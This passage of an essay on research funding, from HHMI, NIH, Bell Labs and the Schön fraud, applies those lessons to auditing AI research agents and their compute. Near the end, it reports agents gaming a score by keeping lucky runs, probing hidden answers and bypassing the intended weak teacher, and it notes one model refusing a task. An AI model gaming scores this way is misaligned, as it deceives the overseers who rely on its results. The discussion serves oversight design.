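The best-known evidence from real laboratories compares NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* describes how HHMI gives the biologists it chooses long-term support without asking for a detailed project plan. An NIH grant pays for a particular project, and the researcher must then compete for a renewal, so an early failure is less dangerous for an HHMI scientist.

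Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI and NIH in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). Because HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, they compared its appointees with scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than with average NIH grant holders. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records most resembled the appointees', and looked at how the two groups' work changed over time.

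After their appointment, HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group's record would predict, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

One objection is that HHMI may simply be good at spotting people who are about to do great work. Comparing each scientist's output before and after the appointment helps address this, but HHMI's selectors may still have seen promise that didn't show up in the publication record. Azoulay and colleagues cite the flops as further evidence against this explanation. If HHMI had only picked rising stars, we would expect its scientists to have more hits and fewer flops, but they had more of both.

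The increase in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it first appears. Flops rose by 35% and all papers by 39%, so flops stayed at about the same share of the total. The share of papers in the top 1% rose by roughly 40%. These comparisons are rough because each percentage comes from a separate estimate, but they suggest better work more than a higher failure rate. But many failed experiments never become papers, so the true failure rate may have risen without showing up in the data.

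Another objection is that HHMI's scientists had more money. That could explain why they published more papers of every kind, including unsuccessful ones. It is a weaker explanation for why the number of highly cited papers grew so much faster than the rest, or why the scientists moved into new topics. But Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, note that HHMI's grants are larger, longer and less restricted than NIH's, so it is hard to tell how much any one feature, including tolerance of failure, contributed to the result.

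Manso also cites a study of start-ups by Tian and Wang, later published as *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (2014). They measured a venture capital firm's tolerance for failure by how long it kept investing in companies that eventually failed. Companies with more tolerant investors produced more patents, and those patents were cited more often. But the patent comparison covers only companies that went public, so it leaves out what investors lost by supporting the others for longer.

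### A grant spent against advice

Mario Capecchi's grant is a good test case for auditors. In 1980, NIH reviewers singled out one of his projects, changing chosen genes, as "not worthy of pursuit", according to Continuum, the University of Utah's magazine. An auditor who compared his work with their advice would have found that he was spending public money on that project.

Accounts of NIH's decision differ. Capecchi wrote in *A Personal View of Gene Targeting* that the agency rejected the proposal, while Azoulay and colleagues report that it funded the application as a whole. In an interview published as *Mario R. Capecchi* (Smith, 2007), he said the grant was "refused with respect to that project", which is consistent with both accounts. According to *Statement from Jeremy M. Berg* (Berg, 2007), one NIH institute had nonetheless given Capecchi and his fellow prizewinner Oliver Smithies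 nearly $20 million in support since 1968.

An auditor has to judge the spending by the evidence Capecchi had in 1980, not by the later prize. The reviewers thought that DNA added to a cell had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence among three billion letters of genetic code. Capecchi had reason to think the chance was better. When he injected more than 100 copies of a gene into a cell, the cell joined them into a single orderly chain, and his laboratory showed that it did this by matching up identical stretches of DNA and recombining them. So cells had the machinery he needed, but he didn't know whether it could find a target in their own chromosomes.

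He also designed a test that could detect a very rare event. His team put a broken copy of a gene into a cell's chromosomes, then injected another copy that was broken in a different place. A cell could get a working gene only by combining the two. Because the team could grow the cells under conditions that only those with a working gene would survive, it could search a huge number of cells for a few successes.

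An auditor with these records could have defended the spending before anyone knew the result. Earlier results made Capecchi's idea plausible, his experiment could detect a rare success, and the possible gain was enormous. An auditor who checked only whether he had followed the advice would have recommended stopping him.

A single success is still weak evidence of how often projects that go against reviewers' advice succeed. Suppose each such project uses 500 GPU-hours and a success saves 100,000. The funder breaks even if one in 200 succeeds. If only one in 1,000 succeeded, the funder would recover only a fifth of the GPU-hours it used, but 5,000 projects would still produce about five successes that people could cite as inspiring examples.

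A funder of AI agents could ask them to record every departure from an approved plan, and the reason for it, before running it. The funder could then compare the results with those of approved experiments. It might also reserve a small part of the budget for departures, so that an agent with a good reason could act on it without hiding the spending.

### NIH's penalty for risk

Capecchi got his renewal, but researchers who take risks are less likely to get one. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 NIH grant cycles that began between 1980 and 2015. A cycle is one period of funding, after which the researcher can compete for another. The two economists judged how risky each grant was from the papers it produced, using four measures. They then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, adjusting for the researcher,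 the grant and the university:

| Sign of a risky grant | Lower renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap between its most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| A paper that later researchers cite without citing its sources | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Combinations of topics new to the researcher | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Combinations of topics that no similar grant was studying | 4.0 | 9.5% |

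These measures capture different kinds of risk. The first measures whether results are a mixture of hits and failures, and the second measures whether work replaces earlier research instead of building on it. The others measure whether researchers leave their speciality or work on something their peers are not studying. None of them measures how likely the researcher thought failure was at the start. The data also omit grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures.

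Some penalty may be justified. Researchers are often overconfident about their ideas, so a funder might reasonably discount those ideas. Public agencies also have to show politicians a steady record of success, and a long run of failures could endanger their budgets even if an occasional breakthrough made up for the failures.

Azoulay and Greenblatt nevertheless think the penalty is too large, for two reasons. First, it is larger for inexperienced researchers and new areas of research, where a funder knows least about what a project might be worth and so has most to learn from trying it. If the penalty only corrected for overconfidence in well-understood projects, one would not expect it to be largest in those cases.

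Second, among the grants that NIH renewed, papers from the riskier ones received more citations in patents. We would expect this if NIH held risky projects to a higher standard. It is weaker evidence that the standard is too high, because the average risky grant that NIH renewed may be much better than the ones it narrowly turned down. Settling the matter would require comparing the risky grants that NIH barely renewed with the safe grants that it barely renewed.

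The renewal data also leave out unsuccessful applications, so a grant that NIH declined to renew looks the same as one whose holder never applied for renewal. A researcher who has moved to a new topic might well apply for a new grant instead of renewing the old one. This could explain part of the penalty for changing topics, though it seems less likely to explain the penalty for uneven results.

In the same data, novelty, unlike risk, was associated with higher renewal rates. A project can be new without being risky, so an agent could exploit this by proposing experiments that nobody has run but whose results are almost certain and fairly uninteresting. A funder who wants risk-taking should therefore ask separately what is new about a proposal and what could go wrong.

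### Longer grants may change little

If fear of losing funding makes researchers cautious, longer grants should make them bolder. HHMI has lengthened its grants from five years to seven for this reason. Myers and Tham tested the idea in a survey of professors at major American research universities. They asked each professor how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. The options included taking on riskier projects, working faster, expanding existing projects and moving further from their current subject.

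Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. This fits Manso's model quite well, since a long grant gives limited protection to a professor who could lose their job before it ends. Longer grants also made both tenured and untenured professors less concerned with speed. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore. A funder therefore can't assume that an agent with twice the compute will try bolder ideas.

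All these effects were small. Making a grant 15–30% longer or larger changed a professor's chance of choosing a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors also cared much more about money than time, and on average would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year.

A real seven-year grant might change people's plans more than they predicted in the survey. The survey also varied only money and time, while HHMI differs from NIH in other ways. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite another survey, in which 78% of scientists supported by a programme called Fast Grants said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them. Together, the surveys suggest that constraints matter to researchers but that a slightly longer grant doesn't remove them.

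Myers and Tham think the design of a grant may affect who applies more than how the winners behave. If so, part of HHMI's success could come from attracting people who already want to take risks. Similarly, a funder might get more exploration from AI agents by choosing a different model than by giving the same model a longer deadline.

### When failure is too cheap

Staff may not believe an organisation that says it welcomes failure. Manso recounts how Bank of America turned 25 branches into laboratories for new services and asked the team in charge to aim for a 30% failure rate. In the first year, only 10% of the team's experiments failed. Its leader worried that too many failures would make the rest of the bank reject the project, and executives considered raising the target to 40%.

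A target failure rate makes sense as a signal to nervous employees, but it would be a poor rule for an AI agent, which can reach any failure rate by adding experiments it expects to fail. The target also doesn't distinguish informative failures from useless ones.

Tolerating failure makes it harder to tell an agent that explores from one that does nothing useful. In the example with the two methods, an agent that tries a new method fails 55% of the time, while an idle agent fails 75% of the time. If the funder initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be exploring or idle, one failure raises the chance that it is idle from 50% to only about 58%.

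An inspection can distinguish idle agents from honest ones much faster. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of idle agents and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. An agent that has failed once is then about 92% likely to be idle if the inspection flags it, and about 23% likely if it doesn't. Manso notes that when a funder has even an imperfect signal of what the agent did, the best contract uses both the signal and the results. This is close to Holmström's argument that funders who rely less on results need to monitor more.

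The three agents that studied the order of training examples show how this might work. A funder who renewed them based on their practice scores would keep the tuner and drop the tester, since only the tuner's score rose. A funder who forgave every failure would keep all three. To keep only the tester, the funder would have to forgive a failure only if the question was still open and the comparison was fair.

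The funder should also not excuse underpowered tests. If failure carries no penalty, an agent's easiest way to finish a difficult project is to run a small test, find no effect and move on.

Even an honest, well-designed experiment may not be worth funding if the project has little time left to use the result. If the new method in Manso's model had a 30% chance of being good instead of 40%, trying it first would lower the expected number of successes over two rounds from 1.0 to about 0.95. Over ten rounds, trying it first would raise the expected number from 5 to about 5.5. A funder should be most tolerant of failure early in a long project, or when many other agents can use what one agent learns.

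## Bell Labs and the case for autonomy

Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, gave its researchers steady funding without asking them for long proposals, and physicists there invented the transistor in December 1947. People who want more support for research often cite it as proof that funders should hire brilliant people and be patient, as Physics Today's *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's gold standard for innovation?* illustrates. Like HHMI, Bell Labs backed people more than projects. But its managers also had several ways to check whether those people were using the money well, which popular accounts tend to leave out.

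### Money from the telephone monopoly

Until 1984, AT&T ran most American telephone service as a regulated monopoly. It owned Bell Labs jointly with its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. In *Memories*, a history based partly on his years there as an engineer, Noll (2015) counts more than 14,000 employees in 1965, about 6% of them in the research division. Most of the others developed equipment for the telephone system or the military. Research took about 0.3% of the telephone system's revenue, and a company without competitors could wait years for a return.

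The telephone system also gave researchers plenty of problems to work on. Arno Penzias, who shared a Nobel prize for research at Bell Labs, called it "a problem-rich environment", according to The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary RD Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026). University scientists had to write proposals and wait for reviewers, but a Bell Labs researcher with an idea only had to convince a department head.

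*The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) uses the transistor to explain why this could work. The research programme began in 1946, and its early reports gave its purpose as learning about semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity less well than metals. The transistor turned out to be an amplifier, but those reports didn't mention one. William Shockley did hope to build an amplifier, but his first design failed. John Bardeen proposed a theory to explain the failure, and experiments to test it produced the first transistor more or less by surprise. What the group learned from those experiments led Shockley to the design that proved most successful.

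A funder who had tied the money to Shockley's first design would have stopped funding the work too early. Nelson reports that nobody pressed the group for practical results for about two years. He also argues that good researchers often have hunches they can't yet put into words, so a director who has only their written case knows less than they do about whether the work is promising.

### What stood in for an audit

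Narain Gehani, who worked at Bell Labs, recalls in U.S. 1's *The Decline of a Research Jewel* that as a researcher there you were "free to pursue your passion". Noll and Nelson both describe a narrower freedom. According to Noll, managers knew how to make researchers feel that they could study anything, but hired only people whose dissertations and interests already fit the laboratory's work. Nelson found no geneticists and few organic chemists on the staff. A laboratory that hires mostly physicists and engineers rarely has to forbid research in unrelated fields.

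James Fisk, the president of Bell Labs, thought that only one or two scientific problems in a thousand would truly reward both science and the company. He wanted the choice of problems to be "a matter of individual responsibility and essentially automatic". If a researcher wandered into a new field, managers avoided interfering at first. If the work went well, colleagues joined in and the lab hired more people for it. If not, managers eventually asked the researcher to "return to the fold, or leave", in Nelson's words. Newcomers got less time to wander than senior people. Managers even asked Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves from space, to change his subject. His discovery founded radio astronomy, so the company did not always want to pay for a topic that was excellent science.

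Managers also compared researchers with one another every year. Each researcher listed their papers, patents, talks and internal reports. Department heads in the same division then met and tried to rank all their staff from best to worst, and a director settled the final order. Researchers who ranked high but earned relatively little got large raises. Noll says department heads favoured their own people and sometimes let personal quarrels affect the ranking. Holmström doubted that comparisons would help much in innovation, but these managers often knew the work well enough to allow for differences between projects.

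Most managers had risen through the ranks as scientists or engineers, and department heads in research were supposed to continue their own research. Noll remembers John Pierce, who was three levels above him, bursting into his office to see a result for himself. Physics World, reviewing Jon Gertner's history *The Idea Factory* (2012), also credits managers with strong technical records and says that it was harder to be "deadwood" at Bell Labs than at a university. Managers did end projects, including a study of intelligence in pigeons and a plan to send signals through hollow metal tubes, which optical fibre later made unnecessary.

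Colleagues saw a lot of each other's work through seminars, internal reports and hallway conversations. Noll says it is a myth that the architects made the corridors long so that people would meet. But managers deliberately put most of the semiconductor researchers in one group, and Nelson thinks this helped produce the transistor.

Finally, the telephone company used the research it paid for. Soon after the first transistor worked, a separate development group took it over, and by 1950 more people were developing transistors than researching them. Putting inventions to use helped show whether they worked, but it was a poor test of whether customers wanted them. Hardly anybody wanted the Picturephone, a video telephone that Bell Labs spent more than $500 million developing with no consumer research beyond a demonstration at a world's fair.

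Ordinary financial controls were easy to get around. Departments lost any equipment money they had not spent by the end of the year, so some rushed to spend what was left. Sometimes, with management's tacit approval, they ordered equipment and had suppliers ship empty boxes so that the money would not lapse. A compute allowance that expires every month would give an agent, or the team running it, a similar reason to start jobs that nobody needs.

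### The right to decide and the power to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why a funder might give up some control. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive who signs whatever the engineers recommend has formal authority, but the engineers have real authority.

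In their model, a funder and an agent each investigate several possible projects, and each has a different favourite. A funder with the right to decide picks its own favourite if it learns enough. If it doesn't, it approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because that is better than guessing. Giving the agent the right to decide encourages it to investigate more, because the funder can no longer overrule it, but the agent will then choose its own favourite.

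Suppose the funder's favourite project is worth B, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that to the funder. The funder learns enough with probability E and the agent with probability e. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the funder can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB if the funder decides, and

eαB + (1 − e)EB if the agent decides.

For example, let B be a saving of 1,000 GPU-hours, and let the funder learn enough half the time. The agent learns enough half the time if the funder can overrule it, and nine times in ten if the funder can't:

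| Who decides | Agent's favourite saves 800 GPU-hours | Agent's favourite saves 600 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | 700 | 650 |
| Agent | 770 | 590 |

The funder should delegate only if the agent's aims are fairly close to its own. It should also keep the decisions it already understands well. If it knew the best project nine times in ten, it could expect at least 900 by deciding for itself, and delegating could not beat that.

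A funder with too many projects to investigate gives up real authority whether it means to or not. OpenAI's researchers each run several agents at once, so many of their approvals may involve little checking. It is less clear that an AI agent would investigate harder if nobody could overrule it, because the model assumes that investigating is a burden to the agent, which may not be true of an AI.

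Aghion and Tirole also argue that a funder discourages initiative by investigating projects in order to overrule the agent, but improves the agent's behavior by checking for known wrongdoing, such as embezzlement. So a funder can let researchers choose their own questions and still check that their data are real.

### How Schön faked his results

Jan Hendrik Schön, a young German physicist, arrived at Bell Labs in the late 1990s, and nobody there checked his data. By then the telephone monopoly had ended, and the laboratory belonged to Lucent, an equipment manufacturer.

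Schön worked on crystals of carbon-based molecules. He covered a crystal with a thin insulating layer, put an electrode on top and applied a voltage, which drew electric charge to the crystal's surface. He reported that with enough charge, some of these materials became superconductors, which carry current without resistance. He also reported making lasers from such crystals and transistors from single molecules. Garisto (2022) writes in *September 2002* that by 2001 Schön was publishing a paper every eight days.

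Many of the figures in these papers did not show real measurements. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes a paper on superconductivity in a plastic that plotted how resistance changed at four levels of charge. Apart from a single point, one of the four curves was another multiplied by 3.96. In another paper, Schön had replaced part of a curve with values from a formula. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told investigators. The results in an unpublished paper about his insulating layers were so regular that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get them.

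Other laboratories spent months trying to repeat Schon's experiments and failed. Goodstein (2002) explains in *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon* that these failures proved little, because results in the field depend heavily on the particular sample and on the skill and luck of the person who made it. A failure could always be the other laboratory's fault.

Identical noise was much harder to explain, because the small random wiggles in every measurement should differ each time. Some Bell Labs researchers noticed that two of Schön's papers, on different materials, had curves with the same wiggles, and they told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton. Schön said he had mixed up the figures and published a correction. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found part of the same curve in a third, earlier paper, and he and Sohn later found two more sets of matching curves. According to Physics Today's *Bell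 Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002), the suspicions now covered six papers, which was too many for one mix-up to explain.

### Why nobody stopped him sooner

Managers had been worried about Schön's work for almost a year. *May 28, 2002* (2012), a blog post by a member of the committee that later investigated him, describes the managers' internal records. From at least the summer of 2001, managers urged Schön to help others reproduce his insulating layers. They told him that confirming his existing results mattered more than announcing new ones. Some of them kept praising the work in public. Cherry Murray, who ran physical research, later said that managers had blamed the problems on sloppiness and poor record-keeping. The committee member thinks they had persuaded themselves that the mistakes were innocent.

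Schön had about twenty co-authors, but none of them saw him make any of the most important measurements. Some supplied materials, such as very pure crystals, and left the rest to him. He made the crucial insulating layers on a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany. Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author on many of the papers, asked him for more data and details but never went to Konstanz to watch. Batlogg later wrote that his requests had not been enough.

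The journals' reviewers saw only finished papers. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told *Physics Today* that reviewers have to assume good faith, because screening every paper for fraud would greatly damage science.

Some of the laboratory's older habits might have helped expose the fraud. In the 1960s, researchers kept their data in bound, numbered notebooks, and a colleague had to read and sign any entry that might lead to a patent. By Schön's time, fewer people kept notebooks, and he wrote early measurements on scraps of paper that he threw away. John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, remembered internal review there as much stricter than at universities, and thought the laboratory had forgotten or abandoned parts of it. The parent company could not expose the fraud by using the inventions either, since Murray had said that one of the most celebrated might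 have no practical use for a decade.

### What the Beasley committee concluded

Bell Labs had no formal policy on research misconduct. In May 2002, its managers asked Malcolm Beasley, a Stanford physicist, to lead a committee of five. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, examined 24 allegations and found that Schön had committed misconduct in 16. They called six others troubling but unproven, and found that the remaining two had no clear connection to his publications. Bell Labs fired Schön immediately.

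Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory. He had no systematic laboratory records, and no working devices because he had thrown some away and damaged others. The committee examined the processed numbers stored in electronic drafts of his papers and showed that he had copied data. But without the raw data, it could not directly confirm or refute his scientific claims. It said that his failure to keep the data made his misconduct worse. The lack of records would also have made it hard to clear him if he had been honest, which is a good reason for a funder to require records before anybody suspects misconduct.

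The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. It had more trouble deciding whether they had done enough to make sure the results were right, because scientists had no widely accepted standard for this. It rejected the idea that every author is responsible for everything in a paper, and considered each person's expertise, seniority and part in the work. A German research agency holds all authors jointly responsible, but Brinkman agreed with the committee that this rule can't work when somebody only supplied a crystal.

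By these standards, most co-authors had met their responsibilities. The committee left Batlogg's case open because it wondered whether such extraordinary claims had required unusually thorough checks. Kirgis and colleagues' main agents rechecked their subagents' results, so they were more careful in this respect than Schön's co-authors.

*Science* retracted eight of Schön's papers in October 2002, according to EBSCO's *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research*, and other journals followed. Bell Labs began requiring researchers to archive their computer records, strike out old entries instead of overwriting them, and post manuscripts internally so that colleagues could comment.

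### One famous laboratory

Schön's case is only a partial test of the system that produced the transistor, because the monopoly and some of the old checks had gone. The evidence from the earlier period also has problems. Nelson warned against generalising from one case. Azoulay and colleagues had a comparison group for HHMI's scientists, but nobody has a matched laboratory with less freedom to compare with Bell Labs. Work by physicists at Purdue University in the 1940s might also have led to the transistor. People remember Bell Labs for its successes, and the list of its Nobel prizes includes research that scientists began or finished elsewhere.

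Few funders could copy the way Bell Labs was financed. Nelson thought basic research made sense only for a company with a wide range of products, because nobody could predict which product a discovery would help. A secure monopoly can fund good research, but it can also waste a lot of money. Western Electric's main customers, the local telephone companies, had little choice but to buy from it, and Noll thinks the lack of competition eventually made the company inefficient.

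Freedom also helped Bell Labs recruit. Nelson says that its salaries were not especially high, but that many scientists would not have worked in any other industrial laboratory. A funder does not need to attract an AI agent in this way. Nelson also considered protecting a career reputation one of a scientist's main reasons to drop unpromising work, and an agent has no such reputation to protect.

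### Nine agents with loose directions

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested how much AI agents benefit from freedom. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model has to learn from a small model's unreliable labels, such as which of two chatbot answers is better. A method scores 0 if the stronger model does no better than the small one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. If the small model were right 60% of the time and the stronger model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brought it to 75% would score 0.75, because it closed 15 points of the 20-point gap.

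Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. Each agent chose its own experiments and could share code and findings with the others.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), researchers gave each of nine agents a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. They also ran nine agents with no directions. These soon crowded into a few similar approaches and made slower progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. The vague directions worked somewhat like Bell Labs' hiring, which spread people across useful fields and left them to find the problems. Each condition had only one team of nine, so some of the difference may be luck.

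Agents performed worse when given more detailed instructions. When the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to analysing the results, agents rushed into full training runs before checking whether an idea made sense. Without prescribed steps, they first tested the idea with little compute. Agents also did worse when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Both findings come from development runs, which the team did not repeat at full scale.

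*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also supports autonomy. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, retrained models to reduce faults such as deception and flattery, and guidance from experienced human researchers did not improve their results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents used the same model and also had plenty of freedom, but reviewers rejected both of their papers, probably because their questions had no automatic score to show when an idea was working.

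A score also gives agents something to game. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit unlimited answers. Some tried many random starting points for training, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, although the model was supposed to learn from its weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

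Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. But repeated submissions can inflate the score of even a method that doesn't cheat, so its performance on new tasks is better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. The team also tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on a much larger model in Anthropic's training system. The method improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

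Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, because agents may then find methods that work but that nobody can explain.

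## Measuring what the compute bought

A funder who gives agents as much freedom as Wen and colleagues did still needs to know what each job was for. At minimum, each job should have a record of who launched it, how many GPU-hours it used, what question it was meant to answer, what result the agent expected, what the actual result was and what decision followed.

### A record for every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a database that would supply part of this record, though its purpose is to let outsiders verify that AI companies are limiting the compute they spend on making models more capable. Each company would log the GPU-hours of every job. For research jobs, it would also log the owner, processor type, time, code and data, and link each job to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started in turn.

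Those links matter to a funder because one agent can start dozens of others. Without them, one agent's forty attempts at the same question could look like forty unrelated jobs. But the database has no fields for the question, the expected result or the decision, since nobody needs them to check a limit on compute. A funder would have to add them. The tester's job from the arithmetic example might then look like this:

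| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Launched by | Tester, on the funder's instructions | Scheduling system, at the start |
| Question | Does ordering examples from easy to hard improve arithmetic? | Agent, before the start |
| Expected result | 30% chance of a gain of at least two points | Agent, before the start |
| GPU-hours | 500 | Scheduling system, at the end |
| Result | No difference beyond the usual variation | Scoring program, at the end |
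| Decision | Keep the old order in the next model | Funder, afterwards |

The scheduling system should not start a job until the agent has entered the question and the expected result, and should then lock both entries. Otherwise the agent could write down its expectations after seeing the answer.

The result should also link to everything needed to rerun the job, which research on agents often leaves out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) looked at 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step traces needed to reproduce a run.

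### TasteVal's compute multiplier

Job records show where the compute went, but a funder also needs a baseline for comparison. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with human experts given the same problems and budget. It divides the work between two agents to measure how well a model chooses experiments separately from how well it writes code.

The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the task and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model is the Researcher. It reports the results without interpreting them, and the Researcher decides what to try next. They continue until the experiments have used 40 hours of GPU time or until 120 hours have passed in total. The Researcher sees its scores on practice data, but its final grade comes from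 hidden test data.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them. In an example task that they wrote but did not use, the Researcher has to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The 24 human experts worked with the same Coder and budgets. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

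The compute multiplier is the compute the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needs. In the paper's example, the expert takes 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model never catches up with the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the expert reached that score after 10 GPU-hours and the model took all 40, the multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25.

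Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage over the experts could be slight or more than fourfold. Its final scores were much closer to theirs. Measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, it got only 14% further than the best expert. A funder who stopped the agent as soon as it matched the expert would therefore save more than half the compute and miss only a slightly better result.

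The standard is strict in one respect, because it compares a model's typical run with the best of about three human attempts. In other respects, the test may overstate the models' ability. Scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, whereas researchers at a leading laboratory may wait weeks to find out whether an idea works on a large model. Results often differ between tasks by a factor of ten or more, which is why the intervals are so wide. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight tasks.

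TasteVal's rules also require the Researcher to use the entire GPU budget, so the test can't show whether an agent can judge when to stop. Kirgis and colleagues' agents judged this badly.

The 40 GPU-hours do not include the tokens the Researcher uses for reasoning, but Jaffe and Sherburn report an average total cost of $282 per run for Opus 5.5. At their price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 40 hours cost $100, so nearly two thirds of the total went to tokens used by the Researcher, the Coder and their helpers. The experts' runs averaged $9,123, mostly in salaries, so counting tokens would not put the humans ahead.

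But it could change a comparison between two agents. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5 reason more during time it would otherwise have spent waiting for results. Its multiplier rose by 38%, although the interval includes no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53%. That might be worthwhile for a laboratory that is short of GPUs but not for a funder who is short of money.

### Comparing methods at equal budgets

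If one method beats another after using more compute, the extra compute may be the only reason. A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget and counts everything they use. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison between several ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write programs for 40 contest problems. Each method had a budget of 600,000 tokens per problem, worth about four dollars, and every call to the model counted toward it.

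One method wrote a new program each time and kept the best. Another, adapted from ShinkaEvolve, kept an archive of earlier programs and included some of them in each prompt. A simpler method, refinement, repeatedly revised one program using its test results. The researchers' own method, FlashEvolve, added rules for building on the best program so far and for restarting when progress stopped.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Tokens per program | Score |
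|---|---|---|---|
| New program each time | 96 | 6,300 | 1,426 |
| Archive of earlier programs | 27 | 22,200 | 1,402 |
| Refinement | 54 | 11,100 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 14,600 | 1,542 |

The archive filled up the prompts, so the budget covered far fewer programs. Even with twice the tokens, the archive method scored 108 points below FlashEvolve, so the size of its prompts was not its only weakness. In the same comparison, the researchers' own method did no better than plain refinement. They used their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve's creators might have got better results.

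This ledger counts tokens but not experiments, the opposite of TasteVal's budget. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, had agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It counted tokens, experiments and human labour together in dollars. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a token ledger would have left out most of the spending.

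METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour to make training 1% faster. It then estimated the budget at which humans would overtake each agent. After METR had spent more than $10,000 on the agents, these estimates ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs.

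An agent that keeps its best result will often keep a lucky one. If it tries 20 useless changes and the random error in each timing has a standard deviation of 0.5%, the best of them will look about 0.9% faster on average. By METR's estimate, a real gain of that size would be worth more than $2,000. The funder should therefore budget for a fresh test of the winning result.

The size of the budget can also determine whether agents or people do better. In a separate note on measuring ability, METR (2026) observes that agents have tended to beat people at small budgets and lose to them at large ones. A funder should compare methods at several budgets and tell each agent its budget in advance, since a sensible plan for a day differs from one for a week. The pattern METR describes may already be changing. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted total spending, Opus 5.5 consistently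 did better than the experts for less money.

Equal budgets should also cover preparation, such as tuning. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined training methods whose inventors claimed they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard method. Part of the apparent advantage came from tuning the new methods' settings more carefully than AdamW's. With careful tuning of both, the best methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

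The comparison should also include the cheapest tool that already does the job. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared AI agents with conventional search programs, which choose a model's training settings by statistical rules. Given the same compute and range of settings, the conventional programs did better than the agents. A hybrid of the two did best, even with a very small language model. The agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better, but a funder can repeat the comparison for little money.

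### Research with no score

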